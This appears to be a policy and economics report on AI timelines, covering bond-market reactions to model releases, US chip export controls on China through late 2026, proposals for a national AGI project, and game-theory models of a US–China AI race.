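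Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that good news about AI makes government debt safer. If the economy grows faster, the US government will collect more tax and is more likely to repay its debt, so lenders will accept a lower yield. But the price of insurance against an American default within five years hardly changed around the releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields might also have widened around good news, but it did not. These checks are imperfect, because the price of five-year insurance reflects little about the distant future, and AI may have made corporate debt safer as well.

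Daniel Björkegren compared releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run them, with releases of closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Building on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, he found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. This would fit the explanation based on unequal gains if investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open models to spread the benefits. But the open and closed models came from different companies, so the difference may have another cause. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which both published open-weight models, they still found that yields fell around good news, though the result was less statistically significant.

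None of these explains why yields did not rise when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 better releases and by 0.5 points around the other 13. But forecasters had put that probability above 95% by late 2023, so almost all of this evidence comes from the first year.

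Other forces should have pushed yields up. Economists who inferred growth expectations from technology companies' capital spending arrived at about 7% a year in the long run, but in their model this growth is so risky that the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* takes the falls in yields around AI releases as a sign that investors have lowered their estimates of the natural rate. PIMCO, a bond manager, has an interest in the question, since falling rates raise the price of the bonds it sells to its clients.

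### A fund that bets on short timelines

Some investors who expect AGI soon have bet on it directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had forecast AGI by 2027 in a widely read essay, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed over $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year.

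American regulators require large investment managers to list their US-traded shares and options every quarter. The fund's filings for 2025 included shares in Core Scientific, which rents out data-centre space, and options to buy shares in the chipmaker Intel. These are bets that AI companies will need more chips and data-centre space. An investor who expects a spending boom but no AGI before 2050 could make the same bets.

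The filings are also incomplete and can appear up to 45 days after the end of a quarter. They leave out short sales, futures and stakes in private companies. They list options at the value of the underlying shares, so a fund that pays $10 million for options on $200 million of shares appears to hold $200 million. If the total grows between filings, the fund may have made money or just attracted new investors.

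A high return over a few months could easily be luck. If a thousand funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row, and journalists would write about those 31. Aschenbrenner's gains are stronger evidence of skill than a random fund's, because he published his forecast before he made them, but they depended on the prices of certain companies during a boom in AI spending. Makers of telecoms equipment also did very well in the late 1990s, but many of their customers went bankrupt soon afterwards.

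Even the whole stock market would be a poor guide to AI timelines. Chow and colleagues point out that shares become worthless if AI kills everyone, so a rise in prices may mean investors expect more growth or that they fear extinction less. The companies that gain most from AI may also be private, with shares that ordinary investors cannot buy, or a government may take over the technology before those companies profit.

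Faster growth can lower share prices, because it raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. In a simple textbook model, a share is worth its next dividend divided by r − g, the interest rate minus the growth rate. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 3% and a price of 50 times the dividend. If people come to expect 3% growth for ever, the interest rate rises to 7% and the price falls to 25 times the dividend. With γ at 1, the higher interest rate exactly offsets the faster dividend growth, so the price stays the same.

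Investors might also buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy the shares as insurance against an AI that takes away their livelihoods, and so pay more than the expected profits would justify. These investors would rather lose money on the shares and keep their jobs. AI agents wrote the whole paper except its preface.

A more direct bet on explosive growth would be to short long-term government bonds and wait for interest rates to rise. The quarterly filings of Aschenbrenner's fund would not show whether it has done this.

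## American chip export controls against China

In October 2022 the United States began to block sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Officials cited the Chinese military's existing use of such chips, but they also wanted to slow China's progress in a technology whose main effects were still to come. While building a data centre too early mostly costs its owner money, imposing an export ban too early can help the rival by giving Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips.

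### What the October 2022 rules restricted

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, required companies to get a licence to send a chip to China if it met two thresholds. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its processing performance had to be at least 4,800. Processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second therefore scores 4,800. Nvidia's A100, which many AI developers were using at the time, scores about 5,000 and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it just met both thresholds and needed a licence.

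Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology, and officials would refuse most export license applications.

Chinese factories could have made the chips that China could no longer import, so the bureau also restricted supplies to those factories. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) explained that American companies could no longer freely send tools or parts to a Chinese factory able to make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). American citizens and residents needed a licence to help such a factory. Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading makers of chip machinery are based, added their own restrictions in 2023.

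### Present weapons and future AI

Most of the reasons given in the 2022 rule concern what China was already doing. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military planning, jam radar and watch its own citizens. The rule's main reference to the future was China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The rule did not mention AGI, and it came out seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

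The expectations are clearer in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech given three weeks before the rule. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies, so it could sell them older products as its own improved. Sullivan called this "sliding scale" out of date. Because so many other technologies depend on advanced processors and memory chips, he said, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Kendler said the October rule was meant to achieve this.

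To deny China only a particular weapon, the bureau could have set the limit at what that weapon requires. Seeking the largest possible lead makes sense only if each new generation of chips will allow something valuable that the last one did not, and neither official specified what that would be. When asked what definition of AI the bureau had used, Kendler replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters instead. The pursuit of the largest possible lead was therefore anticipatory, although nobody can say how large a part of the policy it was, since the same chips can simulate a warhead or train a language model.

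### How the rules changed from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed just outside the limits. Its H800 had over three times the permitted processing performance, but its connections were slow enough to keep it legal. In October 2023 the bureau removed the connection threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that the bureau also added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's processing performance divided by its area. Without this limit, buyers could have combined many small, efficient chips that were each below the main limit. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20.

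The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, and measures processing performance as the rules do.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until the 2023 rules |
| H20 | About 2,400 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
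| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and imposed the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, because it thought the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with other countries. The administration took eighteen months to issue a replacement.

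The Trump administration also changed its mind about the H20, a chip made for China. It halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a critical forum post, puts the H200 at six times the power of the H20.

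The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed in January. Officials would consider each application on its merits if the chip's processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory speed was under a set limit. A seller had to show that American customers would not have to wait, and its shipments of a given chip to China could not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips first. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that Trump imposed a 25% import duty on similar chips at the same time. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing let the government collect its share through the duty.

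Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change by saying that export controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In practice, the administration had returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips but still had over three times the processing performance at which the bureau began restricting chips in 2022.

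Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Fewer chips may have arrived, because approval doesn't guarantee shipment.

### The position in December 2026

In November 2026 the administration restricted Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries, which had been legal. A licence is now required for a data centre anywhere to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model.

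The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as choosing which products to show a shopper, is exempt. This exemption will be hard to police, because Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run recommendation services and develop advanced AI models.

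Courts may decide that the bureau has exceeded its powers. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a new law on the matter. The bureau also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered the rule. WilmerHale reads this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

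At the start of December, Chinese companies could apply to buy large numbers of H200s but could not rent many of the same chips in Malaysia without a licence. The difference has some logic, since a foreign data centre might also offer Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered senators' questions about smuggling, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

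### Why the value of a ban depends on when AI arrives

An export ban does little at first because the rival country still has the chips it bought earlier. It matters more as the country's developers need more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) than those chips can provide. But the ban also forces these developers to buy chips made at home, which brings domestic chipmakers customers and investment.

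Suppose the best AI model needs 100 units of compute when the ban begins, and this requirement doubles every year. Chinese factories can supply 10 units at first, and the ban causes their output to triple every year. Without a ban, Chinese developers would buy American chips, always have 80% of the compute the best model needs, and buy little from Chinese factories. The table shows how much later than American developers they would have enough compute for each year's best model.

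| Years after the ban | Compute needed | Chinese output | Chinese delay with the ban | Chinese delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 90 | 16 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 1,600 | 810 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 6 | 6,400 | 7,290 | None | 4 months |

If AI that decides the balance of power arrives after two years, the ban gives the United States an extra year's lead. If it arrives after six, the ban has made China self-sufficient, and the United States has lost both the sales and its ability to cut China off. Had it kept selling, it could still have imposed a ban in the fifth year, when China depended on American chips. (China would have kept the chips it had already bought, so a late ban would also have taken time to work.)

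The result depends heavily on how quickly Chinese output grows. If restrictions on chipmaking machines limit that growth to a doubling each year, Chinese factories never supply more than a tenth of what the best model needs, and China stays over three years behind whenever the decisive AI arrives. Controls on machines therefore matter most to people who expect that AI to take longer to arrive. Controls on chips alone make more sense for people who agree with the AI Futures Project that AI may surpass the best human researchers in 2027 than for people who expect AGI around 2050, the expert panel's median.

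The example leaves out smuggling, differences in talent and the possibility that developers find ways to use less compute. It also assumes that a lead is worth having, which depends on what the leader does with it. A year's lead could allow more careful safety testing, but the leader might use it to build something more dangerous.

The export controls began in 2022, and China has already started to replace American suppliers. Lifting the controls in 2026 would not undo this, because Chinese leaders would expect another ban. Someone who thinks the 2022 rules were a mistake could therefore still oppose lifting them.

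### How far Chinese models lag

*A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Mint, reports that researchers in both countries put Chinese models roughly six months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar figure by combining many benchmarks into one index and measuring how long the first Chinese model took to match each leading American score. In early 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

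The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The index measured the lead using the votes of people who compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. These votes are a poor guide to the lead in difficult work, because two models can give equally pleasing answers to ordinary questions even if only one of them can complete a week's worth of programming.

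All of these estimates leave out unreleased models, and American companies may have some that are stronger than their public ones. Chinese developers can also train models on the answers of American ones, which lets them catch up on tests with less compute. Above all, nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, so a steady lag of half a year could mean that the controls did nothing or that they stopped China from overtaking the United States.

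Chinese developers have complained about their access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years, and that serving customers used up most of his team's compute. Developers who want state support or more American chips have a reason to complain, but admitting to being behind is embarrassing, so these statements probably deserve some weight.

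DeepSeek is also the best-known evidence against the controls. In December 2024 it published a model that rivalled leading American ones and reported training it on about 2,000 H800s. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, but the 2022 rules had accidentally allowed the H800. DeepSeek showed how much a skilled team could do with limited compute, and American developers could use the same methods with more chips.

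### China's chip output and the leaks

Estimates of China's own AI chip output are poor. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* claims that 900,000 H200s would be twice China's output for 2026, which implies output equivalent to about 450,000 H200s. Introl sells data-centre services and is a weak source for this figure. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that it could make up for this by linking more of them together.

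Much of China's compute still comes from American chips that the controls were meant to deny it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies got 24% of their AI compute by renting chips abroad and 22% from smuggled chips. Smuggling is secret, so the second figure is especially uncertain. If both are about right, nearly half of China's AI compute came through gaps in the rules or their enforcement, and a ban without these gaps would have hurt China much more.

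Smugglers send whole servers through companies in third countries. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Mint describes an indictment in which an inspector went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check the Nvidia-powered servers a customer had bought, but saw only dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones. According to the indictment, the customer had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

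The United States had only eight such inspectors worldwide in 2025, but it plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them. According to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026), Nvidia, which for years said it had no evidence of smuggling to China, announced on 30 November that foreign companies renting out its chips must use software that checks where the chips are.

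The November rule has already changed some plans. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of the data-centre operator Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. Other operators are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Some smaller firms may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. If they do, the rule would lead some Chinese customers to own chips illegally instead of renting them legally.

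### China's countermeasures

China has responded to the controls by restricting materials that other countries need. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips, radar and optical equipment. In December 2024 the United States blacklisted 140 more organisations, most of them in China, and restricted more chipmaking technology. In response, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) reports.

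Rare earths gave China more leverage. It refines about 90% of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machines. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven of them, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. In October it extended the controls to five more and claimed authority over some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule that would have blacklisted thousands more Chinese subsidiaries.

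Trump approved the H200 about six weeks after the meeting. According to ABC News, he said the two leaders had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced ones. China's leverage over rare earths may have helped persuade Trump to approve the sale, but Nvidia had also been lobbying for it. That leverage has the same timing problem as in the chip example. Each time China restricts rare earths, other countries have more reason to open mines and refineries, so the threat will probably weaken over the years.

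China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the government told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. In January 2026 the press reported that customs officials had blocked the H200, though the government later approved some purchases. China is giving up compute now to guarantee customers for its chipmakers. This is sensible if it expects the contest to last for decades, but would put it at a disadvantage if decisive AI arrives in 2028.

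### Whether to tighten or relax the controls

Huang and his allies argue that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. They say that if Chinese developers keep buying Nvidia's chips, they will also keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have less money to improve its own chips. China's efforts to steer buyers towards domestic chips suggest that its officials also think buying from Nvidia holds Huawei back.

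Supporters of tighter controls reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. If Chinese developers want a million chips and Huawei can supply only 300,000, it will sell all of them whether or not Nvidia sells another 500,000. Nvidia's chips would then add to China's compute without taking sales from Huawei. Huang's argument becomes stronger once Chinese factories can meet most of the demand, so better figures for their output would greatly help settle the dispute.

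Critics also worry that the controls provoke China. A country that expects to fall permanently behind may retaliate, refuse to cooperate on AI safety or, at worst, consider sabotage or an attack. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead makes this worse, because it gives the United States no reason to relax the controls, whatever China offers in return. Defenders of the controls can answer that China was spending heavily to become self-sufficient in chips long before 2022, so American restraint might have won little goodwill.

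The Trump administration has shown that it will bargain over chips. This gives China a reason to negotiate, but also rewards it for finding new ways to hurt the United States. The rule on renting chips abroad came out as Trump was preparing to meet Xi again, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Data-centre owners in Malaysia had to decide whether to replace their Chinese customers without knowing if the rule would remain in force after the talks.

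## Proposals for a government AGI project and the race with China

Export controls are meant to slow China down. Some Americans have also wanted their government to build AGI first, through a national project like the Manhattan Project. The US government now talks of a race, but it has left building AGI to private companies.

### The proposals of 2024

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund bets on short timelines, predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Companies might still supply the researchers and data centres, perhaps under something like a defence contract, but the government would take charge of security and decide how to use the results. He thought start-ups could not keep out foreign spies, and that no private company should command a superintelligence.

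That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders first.

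The Manhattan Project is a weak guide to how much government money an AGI project would need. It cost about 0.4% of America's annual output at its peak, or roughly $125 billion a year today. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026. The government had to pay for the whole bomb project because no company was building a bomb in 1942, but several companies were already trying to build AGI in 2024. A government project would mainly have given them things they could not buy, such as protection from spies, priority for electricity and chips, and permission to pool their research. The Manhattan Project's scientists also knew what would count as success, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could not settle on a lasting definition of AGI even for their own contract.

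### What Washington did instead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes its claim that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But the plan left AI development to companies. It proposed to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and sell American AI to allies.

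The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, sounds closer to the commission's idea, because the order calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the mission's purpose is to speed up science with AI. The order directs the Department of Energy to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for research in fields such as fusion and materials. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For the most advanced general models, the mission relies on the companies that the commission wanted to fund.

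On 4 October 2026, days after leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), he had just ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, so the term now covers ordinary AI software as well as superhuman systems. But in his announcement, which Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reproduces, Trump wrote that many people consider the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the Internet".

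Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do about them. They will also consider how agencies could use their existing legal powers to respond better to AI-related hacks and other incidents. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force will not be a research laboratory. The administration does not appear to have announced a budget for it. Clayton thinks "the risk of not being first is high".

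In the latest step, the Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which to pursue, and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. The founding memo is mostly about protecting American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. But a small group of officials who hear about every important AI case in advance could have a good deal of influence over American AI companies.

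The US government has helped companies build faster and has set up offices to coordinate policy, but Congress does not appear to have funded a national effort to build AGI, which is what the commission proposed.

### How a government can control a laboratory without owning it

A government can gain some control over an AI company without buying it. As a customer, it can write conditions into its contracts. It can also ask to test models before their release, or require staff who work on secret projects to have security clearances. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. A government can also punish a company for refusing its terms by barring it from government contracts.

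The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, took several of these steps with Anthropic. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

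In late February Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic a few days to agree. He threatened otherwise to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude or to declare it a risk to the department's supply chain. Amodei objected that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. When the deadline passed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

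Losing the contract would not have hurt Anthropic much, because $200 million was about 2% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. The supply-chain label was more dangerous because it could force other military contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department, and might frighten off customers with no military business. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

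The government never tested its strongest threat in court. The Defense Production Act clearly lets the president move an order for steel or chips to the front of the queue, but it is much less clear that he can use it to make a developer remove restrictions from a model or train a new one. Even if he could, a court order would not make researchers do their best work, and they could resign. A government can therefore use this kind of pressure to gain the use of existing models more easily than to control the research that leads to AGI.

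Competition between companies also weakened Anthropic's position. The department could replace one supplier with another, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the armed forces from getting advanced AI. Staff at a single national laboratory like the one Aschenbrenner imagined would have had no competitor that could supply AI if they refused, but they would have worked for the government.

### RAND's two-country game

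Whether a government should have such a project depends on what it would lead China to do. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice as a game between two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In the game, exactly one of the countries will build AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop it at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks.

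The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both accelerate or neither does, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from catastrophes such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers. The table shows what a country can expect to receive.

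| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) because it is more likely to win, but it also incurs c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, neither country has a reason to accelerate while the other holds back. However, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do so itself, because it will incur c either way and accelerating improves its chance of winning.

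Suppose that first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and that a country accelerating alone wins 80% of the time, so x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Restraint can last only if c is above 2.4. Once both countries expect a race, it can continue however large c is.

The second result depends on the assumption that if one country accelerates, AGI becomes dangerous whoever builds it. This may be true if the danger is war, but a cautious country that wins the race might build a safe system. The numbers change if both sides suffer the loss c only when the winner has accelerated, because a country that accelerates alone then causes that loss 80% of the time.

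| | Cost if either country accelerates | Cost only if the winner accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate alone | 8.4 − c | 8.4 − 0.8c |
| Keep to the baseline alone | 3.6 − c | 3.6 − 0.8c |
| Both accelerate | 6 − c | 6 − c |

In the right-hand column, both countries race if c is below 3. Between 3 and 12, each country does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable whether both race or both hold back. Above 12, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because its caution gives the world some chance of a safe AGI. But 12 is more than first place is worth, so leaders would hold back alone only if they thought hurried AGI would be worse than losing the entire prize.

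When c is between 3 and 12, a country's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. If c is 4, the country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If c is 6, a one-third chance is enough. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing could therefore end a race without changing anyone's view of the danger. Greater fear of an accident would reduce the trust each side needs.

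The game assumes that both countries agree on c, but if they disagree, one government that dismisses the danger is enough to start the race. If American leaders put c at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 5, the Americans will accelerate whatever China does. If China's leaders realise this, they will accelerate too, even though they think the race is a serious mistake.

### How the expected date changes the game

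Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose their pace permanently, AGI may arrive in any year, and they earn ordinary profits from AI until it does. Suppose c is 1, so that accelerating alone has a net gain of 1.4 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, restraint lasts if each country earns at least 0.16 a year more in ordinary profits from it than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, each country has to earn at least 1.4 a year more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when people expect AGI soon.

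This condition may be hard to meet, because it seems unlikely that a country would make more money by going slower than its rival wants to let it. The countries have a better chance of avoiding a race if they can respond to each other. Each could promise to hold back until the other accelerates, and then to race for ever. When AGI is far enough away, this threat works as long as both earn more from developing AI steadily than from racing. But the threat is useless if nobody can detect cheating, and it weakens as AGI approaches because there is less time left to punish a country that cheats.

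Few people in Washington would have discussed a treaty on AGI when most experts thought it was fifty years away. Proposals to race China to build it came once some people expected it within five years.

### Why knowing who is ahead can be dangerous

In RAND's model, countries can only choose whether to accelerate. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. A team's score is its capability minus the safety precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. If the winner's level of safety is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of building a safe AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0, a team is as happy for the rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at 1, it considers the rival's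 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one of two teams has a lead of 0.2 in capability, and both know this. If enmity is 1, the weaker team will abandon safety completely to have any chance of winning. The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the weaker team would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with an unsafe system. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.5 without being overtaken. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

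In this model, adding more teams can also increase the danger. Letting teams know how they compare can increase it too, because they then know how much safety they must sacrifice to win. Kreps, by contrast, favours a more open race because she fears that states will misjudge each other's strength. An inspection agreement could try to avoid both problems by checking whether each side is following safety rules without revealing how good its AI models are, although this may be hard in practice.

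Abraham and colleagues object that the 2016 model does not explain why the teams invest in the race. It also treats safety only as a handicap. A company whose customers will not buy unreliable AI has a commercial reason to make its systems safer, at least against the failures that customers notice.

### What people do when they play the race

Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported on a different kind of game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies. Over several rounds, each covering a few years, they choose policies and research projects, negotiate with each other and spy on each other, while facilitators decide the outcomes. The paper draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

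Races often destabilised the simulated world. Good endings nearly always required cooperation between players who had started with strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Weak cybersecurity let rivals steal advances, and a sudden crisis could change a government's policy within a round. Players also found that a country's interests differed from those of its companies. RAND's model leaves out this conflict because it treats each country as one player.

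Such games are useful for finding moves that nobody had thought of and showing officials how little time they might have to react, but they cannot show how likely a real race is to end in disaster. The designers decide how quickly AI improves and how dangerous it is, so if reckless development often ends badly, that is partly because of the rules they chose. Players risk neither their jobs nor their lives, and they may take dramatic steps because the game ends the same day. The findings also depend on what facilitators noticed and remembered. A controlled experiment would have varied one rule at a time, for example by letting half the groups inspect their rivals' laboratories.

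### Whether China is racing

The commission assumed that the United States had an opponent in the race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted this in 2025. They pointed out that governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. They would expect much more secrecy in a real race.

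Chinese government plans are mostly about using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets with models well short of AGI. Some official documents call for progress in *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Depending on the translation, the same document can look like a plan to build AGI or like ordinary industrial policy.

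China spends heavily on AI, but far less than the United States. Bank of America estimated that China would invest 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in AI in 2025, with more than half coming from the government. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though not all of it in AI. Even if China's total has doubled since 2025, it would still be less than half of theirs. China's government pays for a bigger share than the US government does, but much of this money goes to chip factories and data centres that would be useful for any kind of AI.

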